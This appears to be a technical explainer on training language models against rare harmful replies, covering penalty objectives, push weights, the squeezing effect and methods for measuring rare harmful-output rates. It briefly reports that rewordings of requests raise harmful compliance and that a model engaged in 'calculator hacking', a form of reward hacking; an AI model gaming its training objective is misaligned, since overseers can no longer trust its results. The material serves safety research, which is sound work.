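# Training a language model against harmful completions it already rarely produces: fading gradients and the squeezing effect

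## What it means to train against an unlikely harmful completion

Negative training lowers the probability that a language model gives to text someone has marked as bad. In most training, developers instead collect good text and raise its probability. Researchers have used negative training to make models less repetitive, remove memorised passages, discourage wrong answers in mathematics and suppress harmful replies.

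Harmful replies are harder to train away once a model rarely produces them. Suppose a chat model refuses a dangerous request almost every time. A developer samples many thousands of replies to that request and finds a handful that comply, which can then be used as examples to train against. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) argued in *Large Language Model Unlearning* that user reports and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output) supply bad answers at lower cost than hired writers supply good ones. How much a training update can reduce the probability of an already rare reply depends on how the model assigns probability.

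### From logits to the probability of a reply

A language model writes in tokens, units about the size of a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one, so a token can lose probability only if some other token gains it. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

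Suppose that a model has just read a harmful request and that only four tokens could open its reply. (Real vocabularies are vastly larger, and these numbers are invented.)

| First token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (as in "I can't help") | 8 | 0.880 | −0.13 |
| "Sorry" | 6 | 0.119 | −2.13 |
| "Sure" | 1 | 0.0008 | −7.13 |
| "Step" | 0 | 0.0003 | −8.13 |

The most likely next token here is "I". Greedy decoding takes the top token at every step, so it would refuse every time. Sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities and would open with "Sure" about 8 times in 10,000.

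A language model gives each token in a reply a probability based on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole reply is the product of these probabilities. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

A developer who wants to make a harmful behaviour rarer has only specific stored replies to train against, and each reply can be far less likely than the behaviour. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 8 times in 10,000, and complies every time it does. Take one stored reply that opens with "Sure" and runs for another 99 tokens, each with a probability of one half given what came before. Its log-probability is about −76, which means a probability of roughly one in 10^33, so the developer will almost certainly never see that exact string again. The behaviour is some thirty orders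 of magnitude more likely than the string because an enormous number of other strings also begin with "Sure".

The example also shows that compliance is unlikely almost entirely because of the harmful opening, the first tokens of a complying response. After "Sure", the model finds the tokens that follow about as probable as those in ordinary text.

### Training on a stored reply

Supervised fine-tuning is the plainest way to train on a stored text. For a prompt x and a stored reply y, training minimises

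L_SFT = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything in the reply before it. Minimising this loss raises the probability of each token in turn. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as a per-token update, and contrasts it with preference training, which works on whole responses and can also tell a model what to avoid.

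The loss compares the model's predictions with the stored text, not with text the model would have written itself. At position 2 of the example reply, the model has to predict the next token from the prompt plus "Sure", although it would almost never have written "Sure" itself. Practitioners call this teacher forcing. Penalties on stored replies use it too, as *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) points out for DPO, a method described below. So a penalty on the 100-token reply acts at 100 positions, 99 of which follow text the model rarely writes.

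Several methods also need a fixed point of comparison. This is the reference model, a frozen copy that usually comes straight out of supervised fine-tuning. For any reply y, the quantity

d(y) = log p(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x)

gives the distance that training has moved the reply's log-probability. It starts at zero, and it goes negative as the reply becomes less likely than it was.

On-policy training uses replies sampled from the current model, while off-policy training uses text from another source, such as a human writer, another model or an old dataset. Ren and Sutherland expect off-policy replies to be mostly ones to which the current model assigns low probability. The developer's file can contain both kinds. Replies sampled from the model just before training are on-policy for the first update but become more off-policy with each later one, and replies that a red-teamer wrote by hand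 are off-policy from the start. An on-policy reply can also be rare, if the developer drew enough samples to catch it.

### The main penalties

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "negative gradient" for any update that explicitly lowers the likelihood of certain responses. In its comparisons, methods with a negative gradient or on-policy sampling generally beat methods that only raise the likelihood of good text from a fixed dataset. Five kinds of penalty are relevant here.

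Unlikelihood training comes from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, who had no interest in harm. Their problem was repetition: under greedy decoding, 43% of the short word sequences in their model's continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. For a penalised token with probability p they added the loss

L_UL = −log(1 − p)

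to ordinary training, and they took the penalised tokens from words that had already appeared in the context. The loss is large when p is near one and vanishes as p approaches zero.

Gradient ascent takes the ordinary training loss and climbs it. Written as something to minimise, the loss is

L_GA = log p(y | x)

and it has no floor, since a log-probability can fall for ever. Yao and colleagues tried it on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, and found that the loss on the stored bad replies was a poor guide to behaviour. After about 200 batches that loss had climbed to around 60, so the stored strings had all but vanished from the model's distribution, and the model was still answering harmful prompts harmfully. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, by which time the example replies consisted of nothing but whitespace. Yao and colleagues also show a failed case in which about 1,000 batches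 of gradient ascent left OPT-1.3B producing nonsense on ordinary prompts too. They accept nonsense in answer to a harmful prompt, because their aim was only to stop the harm. For a chat model that already refuses politely, whitespace would be a step backwards.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name, works on pairs. For each prompt the developer supplies a chosen response, here a refusal, and a rejected response, here the bad reply on file. The loss is

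L_DPO = −log σ(β d(chosen) − β d(rejected))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting that controls how closely the model should stay to the reference. Only the gap between the two d values enters the loss. It can therefore improve while both responses become less likely, provided that the rejected one falls faster.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is DPO with the chosen response left out:

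L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ(−β d(y))

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced NPO because gradient ascent kept wrecking their models, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. The NPO loss cannot fall below zero, and it turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns the biographies of 200 fictitious authors and then has to forget some of them. NPO gave reasonable results when forgetting half of the data, while earlier methods struggled to forget even a tenth.

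Reinforcement learning with negative rewards finds its own bad examples. The model writes replies, a checker scores each one +1 or −1, and the update lowers the probability of those that scored −1. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, isolated this half of the process, for which the loss on a prompt x is

L_NSR = Σ p(y | x), summed over all wrong replies y

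The negative sample reinforcement (NSR) loss is the probability that the model answers wrongly, not the probability of any one string. Zhu and colleagues trained two small open models on mathematics problems using only the models' own wrong answers, and both improved. Qwen3-4B reached 94.0% on a standard test with one attempt per problem, close to the 94.5% it scores when allowed to reason at length first.

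Wrong answers in mathematics are common, though. Zhu and colleagues sampled eight replies per problem. With the chat model that opens with "Sure" 8 times in 10,000, about 0.6% of eight-reply batches would contain a compliant reply, and the rest would contain nothing to penalize.

### An early trial on malicious replies

The closest early precedent for the developer's plan is *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019). He and Glass worked with small recurrent networks, an older design than today's chat models, trained on three collections of dialogue. They wrote 500 malicious sentences, such as "you are stupid", and another 500 similar sentences that they kept for testing.

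For each malicious sentence on the training list, a search algorithm looked for a "trigger", an input that would make the model give that sentence a high probability. On two of the three datasets, the sentence counted as a hit only if every word in it was more probable than the average word of a genuine reply. On Switchboard, its words only had to meet that threshold on average. After each hit, He and Glass alternated a gradient ascent step to make the sentence less likely with an ordinary training step on normal dialogue, until the sentence no longer counted as a hit.

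| Dialogue data | Training list, before → after | Test list, before → after | Test list, after adding 2,000 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 16.4% → 0% | 12.6% → 2% | 0% |
| Switchboard | 27.8% → 3.8% | 27.6% → 13.4% | 2.6% |
| OpenSubtitles | 40.7% → 5.8% | 36.6% → 12.2% | 6% |

The figures are the share of sentences for which the search found a trigger. The fall on the test list is encouraging because the models never trained against those sentences. The penalty affected sentences beyond those in the training list, and this effect was larger when the list contained more paraphrases. But the test sentences were very similar to the training ones ("you are so stupid"), so the result only shows generalisation to close variants.

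He and Glass report that their training did little or no damage to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. That description fits Ubuntu, where perplexity rose from 59.5 to 60.4 in the run without paraphrases, better than it fits OpenSubtitles, where it rose from 70.8 to 77.9. They also noticed that common words in the malicious sentences were losing probability everywhere, so they exempted words like "you" and "are" from the penalty. In "i hate you", only "hate" was penalized. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) observes that many reinforcement-learning methods still push down every token of a wrong answer with equal strength.

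### When the bad reply is already rare

He and Glass stopped training against a sentence once it had become unlikely. The developer's bad replies are already about that unlikely when training starts. The other penalties were also developed for text that models produce readily: repeated phrases, memorised biographies, and wrong answers that appear within a few samples. Whether they also work on a rare reply depends on two questions.

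When "Sure" has a probability of 0.0008, the unlikelihood loss is also about 0.0008, so training has almost nothing left to reduce. Gradient ascent on the same token has no such limit and keeps lowering its log-probability for as long as the developer runs it.

The probability removed from a harmful completion has to go to other outputs. Ren and Sutherland found that a negative gradient on an unlikely output tends to move probability from most of the alternatives to the single most likely one, which they call the squeezing effect. At the first token of the example, this makes "I" more likely and "Sorry" less likely, so one refusal replaces another. One token later, after "Sure", the most likely continuation may well be the next line of a harmful answer, which the squeezing effect could then make more likely.

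## Measuring how likely the harmful behaviour is, before and after training

A developer training against a rare reply needs to measure, before and after training, how often the model complies with the request. The log-probability of the stored reply is the easiest number to get, because training already computes it, but it is a poor measure of behaviour.

### One string and the whole behaviour

Suppose a stored harmful answer has 200 tokens, with an average log-probability of −0.7 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per token, which corresponds to a probability of about one half. The whole answer then has a log-probability of −140 nats, or a probability of about 10^−61. The same model may still answer the same prompt harmfully one time in ten, because nearly all of that 10% comes from other harmful answers, as with the earlier 100-token reply. If training erased the stored answer and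 changed nothing else, the harmful rate would fall by only about 10^−61.

Penalizing one text can also lower the probability of similar texts, as it did in He and Glass's trial, but the log-probability of the stored reply doesn't measure how far this effect has spread.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how readily Anthropic's Claude models would give instructions for making dangerous substances. In most of their experiments they used the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. They note that this misses the same instructions with the words in a different order, so in a smaller experiment they sampled at least 100 replies to each query and counted those containing a keyword that signalled the instructions. Counting replies measures the behaviour more directly but takes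 far more computation. The fixed sentence's probability is an acceptable substitute if nobody has trained the model against that sentence. After negative training on it, the probability would mostly measure whether the model had unlearned the sentence.

### Reading a reply token by token

The log-probability of a stored reply is more useful when the developer splits it by token. One pass over the prompt and the reply gives log p(y_t | x, y_<t) at every position. The table compares two invented models on the same 200-token answer. Each model complies if and only if its reply starts with the answer's first token.

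| Log-probability | Model that complies 10% of the time | Model that complies 8 times in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First token | −2.3 | −7.1 |
| Average of the other 199 tokens | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| Whole answer | −140 | −140 |

One model complies 125 times as often as the other, but their totals are the same because a difference of about 0.02 per token over the rest of the answer cancels the gap at the opening.

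For a chat model that nearly always refuses, the developer should expect a profile like the right-hand column, with a dip at the harmful opening, and should check this on the actual replies. An odd choice of word can also cause a dip, especially in a reply that a red-teamer wrote by hand. To tell the two apart, the developer can sample continuations from just before and just after the dip. If the share of harmful continuations jumps from under 0.1% to nearly 100%, the token begins compliance. If the share hardly changes, the token is only unusual wording.

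The profile also helps after training. Suppose the stored answer's log-probability has fallen from −140 to −200, which makes the answer about 10^26 times less likely. A drop of 0.3 nats at each of its 200 tokens would be enough to cause this. At the first token, that drop takes the probability of "Sure" from 8 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000, so the model begins to comply only about a quarter less often.

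### What plain sampling can show

The direct way to measure behaviour is to sample replies and count the harmful ones. If the true rate is p, then n independent samples all come back harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 10,000 harmless samples rule out rates above about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. A rate of one in a million would still produce about 1,000 harmful replies over a billion queries, and ruling it out takes about three million harmless samples.

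A small sample can miss rare behaviour entirely. A developer who draws 1,000 replies from the model that complies 8 times in 10,000 has a 45% chance of seeing no compliance. Measuring a change takes even more samples. Suppose training halves the rate to 4 in 10,000. With 10,000 samples before and 10,000 after, the developer would expect about 8 harmful replies and then about 4, a difference that often arises by chance. With 100,000 samples each time, counts near 80 and 40 would leave little doubt that the rate had fallen.

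In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get round a refusal). For each request they took one greedy reply and 10,000 sampled replies, and a judge model scored each reply for harm. The figures below are shares of the 313 requests.

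| Model | Greedy reply was harmful | At least one of 10,000 samples was harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to get a harmful reply even if the model never complied. The Olmo row suggests that this judge's error rate is lower. Even if all of the 17.9% there came from false alarms, the judge would be wrongly flagging only about 2 harmless replies in 100,000, assuming the errors fall evenly across requests. If it errs about as often on Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, most of the 74% reported for that model is real.

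### Estimating a rate from fewer samples

Drawing 10,000 replies to every prompt, before and after every training run, gets expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a long-established method for rare events. They draw replies from a comparison model, which is an altered version of the target that complies far more often, and then correct for the substitution. With k replies x_1, …, x_k to a prompt c, the estimated harmful rate is

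(1/k) Σ_i h(x_i) · p(x_i | c) / q(x_i | c)

Here p is the target model's probability for a reply, q is the comparison model's, and h is 1 if the judge labels the reply harmful and 0 if not. Suppose half of the comparison model's replies are harmful, and the target model is 1/500 as likely as the comparison model to produce each of those. The estimate is then 0.5 × 1/500, or one in a thousand.

The estimate is right on average for any comparison model that can produce every reply the target can, but its variance depends heavily on which comparison model is used. If the comparison model differs too much from the target, it writes harmful replies that the target would almost never write. Most of the weights p/q are then close to zero, and one or two replies determine the result.

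Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of around 10^−4 from 500 samples, and they matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They checked the estimates against 10,000 plain samples per prompt and left out prompts where those samples contained no harmful reply, so the check only covers rates down to about 10^−4. They also report much smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10^−12 for one request to Phi-4, which are far too low to confirm this way.

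Importance sampling can give too low an estimate after negative training. If training has moved probability to harmful wordings that the comparison model seldom writes, 500 samples will probably miss them. It would be safer to build a new comparison model from the trained model and to check a few prompts by plain sampling.

The rate for one prompt is also a poor guide to the rate for the same request in other words. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without adversarial tricks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate for one request about spreading xenophobia rose from roughly one in ten million to 28% under its most dangerous rewording. The lower figure is outside the checked range, but plain sampling supports the pattern. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 replies to each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original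 requests and to 61% when the worst rewording of each was used.

### Rare outputs across many prompts

Other methods estimate how often a rare output occurs over a distribution of prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple version of this problem. Their models decode greedily, so each prompt has one fixed outcome, and they estimated the fraction of random prompts for which a chosen token is the most likely one. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers, much smaller than chat models. The prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as random Spanish tokens or hexadecimal characters.

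To find the true rates, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and distribution. They kept tokens with rates between 10^−9 and 10^−5 and gave each estimator only 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to be useful. Two of their four estimators use importance sampling, which searches for prompts that make the token more likely and then corrects for the bias this introduces. The other two extrapolate from the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. One splits the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different prompts, so that n real samples yield n² artificial ones. The other fits a bell curve to the gap between the chosen token's logit and the highest one. Both search methods beat recombination, and the bell-curve method did barely better than a constant guess.

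Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to how Wu and Hilton scored the estimators. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often find no prompt that works and return exactly zero, where Wu and Hilton's loss function is undefined. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu used a loss that stays finite at zero, and found that the best estimator depends on how heavily each kind of mistake is penalised. Their own method, which also works on activations, did best or nearly so when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more, recombination could do best because it tends to overestimate. A developer looking for harm has good reason to prefer an estimator that errs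 on the high side, since a false zero could make an unsafe model appear safe.

For a single prompt, a developer can read the probability of an opening token such as "Sure" directly from the softmax output, without any of these methods.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in whole responses, using only the text that a model returns. Its method, RARETRAP, generates random prompts by a fixed recipe, runs the model on 1,000 of them and keeps the 10% with the most extreme responses. It then varies those prompts, accepts only variants whose responses are at least as extreme as the least extreme one it kept, and selects the top 10% again. Each selection multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If 40% of responses pass the target after two selections, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.004. Using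 3,700 queries to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the method estimated a probability of about 3 × 10^−4 that a response would be at least 20,000 tokens long.

Eshra and colleagues tested RARETRAP on excessive length and repetition, not harmful content, and it may not carry over easily. When the target is a long response, RARETRAP can select a 2,000-token response over a 500-token one because it is closer to the target. If a judge gives nearly every refusal the lowest score, RARETRAP has almost no basis for choosing between them. Its estimates agreed with plain sampling in the four set-ups where Eshra and colleagues compared the two, and they claim accuracy only within that range. The recipe for prompts relies on a second language model, and changing that model moved some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results should not be read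 as expected rates in deployment.

Jones and colleagues use a small set of prompts to forecast the risk of harmful replies in a much larger set. They start with each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled reply shows the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Because much of the risk comes from the few prompts where p is highest, they take the ten highest-scoring prompts and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extending the line predicts the highest p in the larger set.

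Jones and colleagues tested this on model-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From between 100 and 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce a fixed harmful output. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. When they instead sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for keywords, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5, probably in part because the probabilities were larger. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that future prompts resemble past ones, which fails if attackers change their prompts in response to refusals. For negative training, the forecast is a useful addition to the average rate, because a penalty could lower the average without making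 harmful output less likely on the worst prompts.

### A before-and-after protocol

A fair comparison changes only the model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared successive OpenAI models this way in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off real conversations with an older model after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They used a grader with fixed instructions to estimate the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then applied the same grader to real traffic after release. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the objective used in training), where they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated setting and the real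 one, so a developer should use the same system prompt, tools and sampling settings when measuring before and after training.

Ordinary traffic is too thin a source for very rare replies, though. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000. If one conversation in 10,000 contains the dangerous request and the model complies 8 times in 10,000, harmful replies make up 8 in 100 million. The developer has to measure on the dangerous prompts themselves:

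1. Before training, fix a list of prompts that includes the original request and several rewordings. Keep some of the rewordings out of training.
2. Collect paraphrases of the penalised answer and keep them out of training too. Record the log-probability of each, token by token, alongside that of the penalised answer.
3. Fix the judge, its threshold, the sampling settings and the number of samples per prompt. Choose that number from the smallest change worth detecting.
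4. Sample replies and judge them. Have a person read every reply that the judge flags, which takes little time when the behaviour is rare.
5. Train the model, then repeat the measurements with the same prompts, paraphrases, judge and settings.

If the penalised answer loses 60 nats of log-probability and its paraphrases lose only 2, the model has mostly learned to avoid one string. Paraphrases can even gain probability, for reasons given in a later section. A similar fall in both is more encouraging, but the judged rate is still the deciding measure, because no list of paraphrases covers every harmful answer.

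The judge has to assess what a reply does, because a search for the stored text misses the same instructions in new words, and a keyword search can flag a refusal that mentions the substance in a warning. Training can also change the kind of text that reaches the judge. A model that produces only whitespace after training has a harmful rate of zero, so someone should also read a sample of the replies the judge passes.

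## Choosing the penalty: how hard each objective pushes on a rare token

When a developer chooses a penalty for a rare harmful reply, the main difference between the options is how strongly each one acts on a token that already has a low probability. Their loss functions look different, but at any one token they all change the logits in the same direction and differ only in the size of the change. At a probability of 10^−4, the largest change is 10,000 times the smallest.

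### One update with different weights

Gradient ascent on the loss minimises log p_y, where y is the penalised token. The gradient of log p_y with respect to the logits is e_y − p, where e_y is a list with 1 at the penalised token and 0 everywhere else, and p is the list of the model's probabilities. With step size η, one update changes the logits by

Δz = −η(e_y − p)

The penalised token's logit falls by η(1 − p_y), and every other token's logit rises by η times its own probability. By the chain rule, any other penalty L that depends on p_y gives the same update multiplied by one more factor:

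Δz = −ηw(e_y − p), with w = p_y × dL/dp_y

The factor w is the push weight. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same structure, with the opposite sign, for losses that raise a target token, and describes it as a gate multiplied by an error.

For gradient ascent, w is 1. The unlikelihood loss −log(1 − p_y) has derivative 1/(1 − p_y), so w is p_y/(1 − p_y), as Welleck and colleagues also find. Minimising the probability itself gives w = p_y. Zhu and colleagues' loss for wrong answers does this on average, but because it trains on sampled replies, it pushes at full strength in the rare cases when the model samples a bad one.

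In both NPO and DPO, the weight w depends on r, the penalised response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) writes the NPO loss as (2/β) log(1 + r^β), which gives w = 2r^β/(1 + r^β), as Zhang and colleagues also derive. If the chosen response keeps its reference probability, DPO's rejected term has w = βr^β/(1 + r^β). Ren and Sutherland write this weight as β(1 − a), where a is the value of σ(…) in the DPO loss, so it never exceeds β.

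The table gives w at four probabilities. It treats the penalised response as a single token and sets β to 0.1. NPO and DPO each have two rows because their weights depend on the token's starting probability.

| Objective | w | p = 0.5 | p = 10^−2 | p = 10^−4 | p = 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikelihood | p/(1 − p) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Minimising the probability | p | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
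| NPO, first update (r = 1) | 2r^β/(1 + r^β) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NPO, after a fall from 0.5 | same | 1 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| DPO, first update (r = 1) | βr^β/(1 + r^β) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| DPO, after a fall from 0.5 | same | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.021 |

In the four-token example, "Sure" has a probability of 0.0008. One gradient ascent update with η = 1 lowers its logit by almost 1 and its probability to about 0.00013. One unlikelihood update with the same step size changes each logit in the same direction, but only 0.0008 times as much, and lowers the probability of "Sure" by about 0.14% of its value. Both updates also raise the logit of "I" more than that of "Sorry", which is the start of the squeezing effect.

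### What makes a penalty fade

Unlikelihood and DPO both weaken as training succeeds, but only unlikelihood also pushes weakly on a response that was rare to begin with. Its weight depends on the token's absolute probability, while DPO's depends on how far the response's probability has fallen relative to the reference model. A rejected response with a probability of one half and another with a probability of one in a million both start at r = 1, so DPO starts by pushing on both with the same weight, β/2.

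DPO's weight also falls slowly. It is proportional to r^β/(1 + r^β), which starts at 0.5. At β = 0.1, once a response has become a million times less likely, r^β is 10^−0.6, or about 0.25, and the fraction is 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. The response therefore keeps about 40% of its original weight. DPO's weight starts at only a twentieth of gradient ascent's, but a larger learning rate makes up for that, whereas no fixed learning rate can make up for a weight that shrinks with the token's probability.

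How quickly NPO's weight shrinks depends heavily on β. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning* sets β to 0.9 for NPO. At that value, a tenfold fall in the token's probability cuts the weight to 22% of its starting value, compared with 89% at β = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues argue that NPO diverges more slowly than gradient ascent because its weight becomes tiny once the text is far less likely than under the reference model. For a single token at β = 0.1, the probability must fall by many orders of magnitude before the weight becomes tiny.

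A developer could also build a penalty that fades at any chosen rate as a token's absolute probability falls. Wang and colleagues study the loss (1 − p^α)/α, which raises a target token's probability and has the gate p^α. Reversing its sign and dropping the constant gives the penalty p^α/α, which has w = p^α. Minimising this penalty approaches gradient ascent as α goes to zero and is the same as minimising the plain probability at α = 1. With α = 0.1, a token at 10^−4 would still get a weight of 0.40.

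For real replies, though, r is the ratio for the whole response. The 200-token answer from the previous section lost 0.3 nats at every token, or 60 nats in all, so r^0.1 = e^−6, or about 0.0025, and the weights of both NPO and DPO have dropped to roughly 0.5% of their starting values. The penalty has almost disappeared because the 199 tokens after the opening became slightly less likely, even though the opening itself has barely changed. Cutting the rejected response off soon after the harmful opening would delay this, since fewer tokens would contribute to the drop.

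The probability of the chosen response, here the refusal, normally changes too. If c is that probability relative to the reference, the DPO weight becomes β(r/c)^β/(1 + (r/c)^β). The weight shrinks sooner if the refusal becomes more likely. If the refusal and the harmful reply both become less likely by the same factor, the weight stays at β/2 and training keeps pushing on both.

### How fast a rare token keeps falling

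The push weight also determines how long each penalty takes to make a rare token much rarer. Because every logit moves, the change in the penalised token's log-probability after one small update is

Δ log p_y = −ηw(1 − 2p_y + Σ_j p_j²)

For a rare token, the bracket is close to k = 1 + Σ_j p_j², which lies between 1 and 2. k is near 1 when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and near 2 when one token dominates. In the four-token example, k is 1.79. Suppose a developer repeats the update t times with η = 1, on logits that can move independently.

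Under gradient ascent the log-probability falls by k at every step, so the probability shrinks exponentially. Under unlikelihood w is about p, each step removes about kp², and the solution is

1/p = 1/p_0 + kt

where p_0 is the starting probability. In the long run the probability falls only as 1/t. To halve a token at 10^−4, 1/p has to go from 10,000 to 20,000, which takes between 5,000 and 10,000 steps.

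For DPO, r^−β eventually grows by about kβ² per step, so r falls as t^(−1/β). At β = 0.1 that is t^−10, which is much faster than unlikelihood but still slower than exponential. This rate applies only once r^β is well below 1. For a single token, r must fall enormously to reach that point, and until then the decline looks close to exponential. NPO has the same long-run rate but reaches it sooner because its weight is 2/β times as large.

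| Objective (β = 0.1) | Unit steps to halve a token at 10^−4 | Unit steps to make it a million times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | under 1 | 7–14 |
| NPO | under 1 | 11–22 |
| DPO, rejected term only | 7–14 | 220–440 |
| Unlikelihood | 5,000–10,000 | 5–10 billion |

These figures are derived, not measured. A real model computes its logits from shared parameters, so an update at one position also changes other positions and other prompts, and a unit step here doesn't convert simply to a step of actual training. The ratios between the rows are more informative than the step counts. Reducing the probability of "Sure" from 8 in 10,000 to one in a million would take about four unit steps with gradient ascent but roughly half a million with unlikelihood.

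The optimiser can mask part of this difference. Adam, a common choice, divides each parameter's update by a running average of that parameter's recent gradient sizes. If unlikelihood on rare tokens is the only loss in the run, Adam largely cancels out the small weight, and the model may still change noticeably. If the run also includes ordinary training, the ordinary gradients dominate the running average, and the penalty contributes little to the update. Adam doesn't change how strongly an update pushes on each token of a reply relative to the others, and for unlikelihood that imbalance is the bigger problem.

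### Why unlikelihood works token by token

The 100-token reply from the first section has a probability of about one in 10^33. If a developer applied the unlikelihood loss to the whole reply, as −log(1 − P) with P the reply's probability, every token would get a push weight of about 10^−33. DPO and NPO can work on whole replies because r starts at 1 however small the probability is. The unlikelihood loss doesn't divide by a reference probability, so the developer has to apply it to each token separately.

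Welleck and colleagues also have a "sequence-level" version. The model continues a prompt, and the loss adds up −log(1 − p) over every token in the continuation that belongs to a repeated phrase. "Sequence-level" refers to the use of the model's own continuation instead of text from the training data. Each term in the loss still contains the probability of a single token.

This works well on text that a model readily produces. When Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium this way, the share of repeated four-word sequences under greedy decoding fell from 50.6% to 4.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it only to 46.0%. The penalty applied to tokens the model had just picked as its top choice.

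In a rare harmful reply, most of the push falls on the wrong tokens. The opening token, "Sure", gets a push weight of 0.0008, while each of the 99 tokens after it, at a probability of one half, gets a weight of 1. The opening receives less than one part in 100,000 of the total weight, so training mostly lowers the probability of the ordinary words in the answer and barely changes the probability that the model begins to comply. Multiplying the whole loss by 1,250 would restore a weight of 1 at "Sure", but it would also raise the weight on each later token to 1,250, so the coefficient would have to apply only to the opening.

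Gradient ascent gives every position a weight of 1. It pushes hardest on the logit of "Sure", at nearly 1, compared with one half for each later token. The later tokens still make up about 98% of the total push because there are 99 of them.

Many of the later tokens do no harm in themselves. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a student model to move away from a teacher that reasons badly on purpose, rejects plain unlikelihood partly because punctuation, spaces and ordinary grammatical words have very high probabilities and would get the strongest penalty. Welleck and colleagues tried penalising tokens indiscriminately, choosing them at random from their main model's continuations whether or not they were repeats. Penalising 10% of the tokens cut repetition under greedy decoding from 42.9% to 25.3%, but penalising 90% left it at 43.4% and halved the number of distinct tokens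 in the continuations.

The unlikelihood gradient on the logits stays bounded even as the penalised token's probability p approaches 1. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, conclude that it explodes, because the weight w = p/(1 − p) multiplies the gradient on every other token's logit and is already 99 at p = 0.99. But at that point all the other tokens together have a probability of only 0.01, so their logit gradients add up to 99 × 0.01 = 0.99 in magnitude. The gradient on the penalised token's own logit is exactly p, as their derivation also shows. The loss and w both go to infinity as p approaches 1, but e_y − p shrinks at the same rate as w grows.

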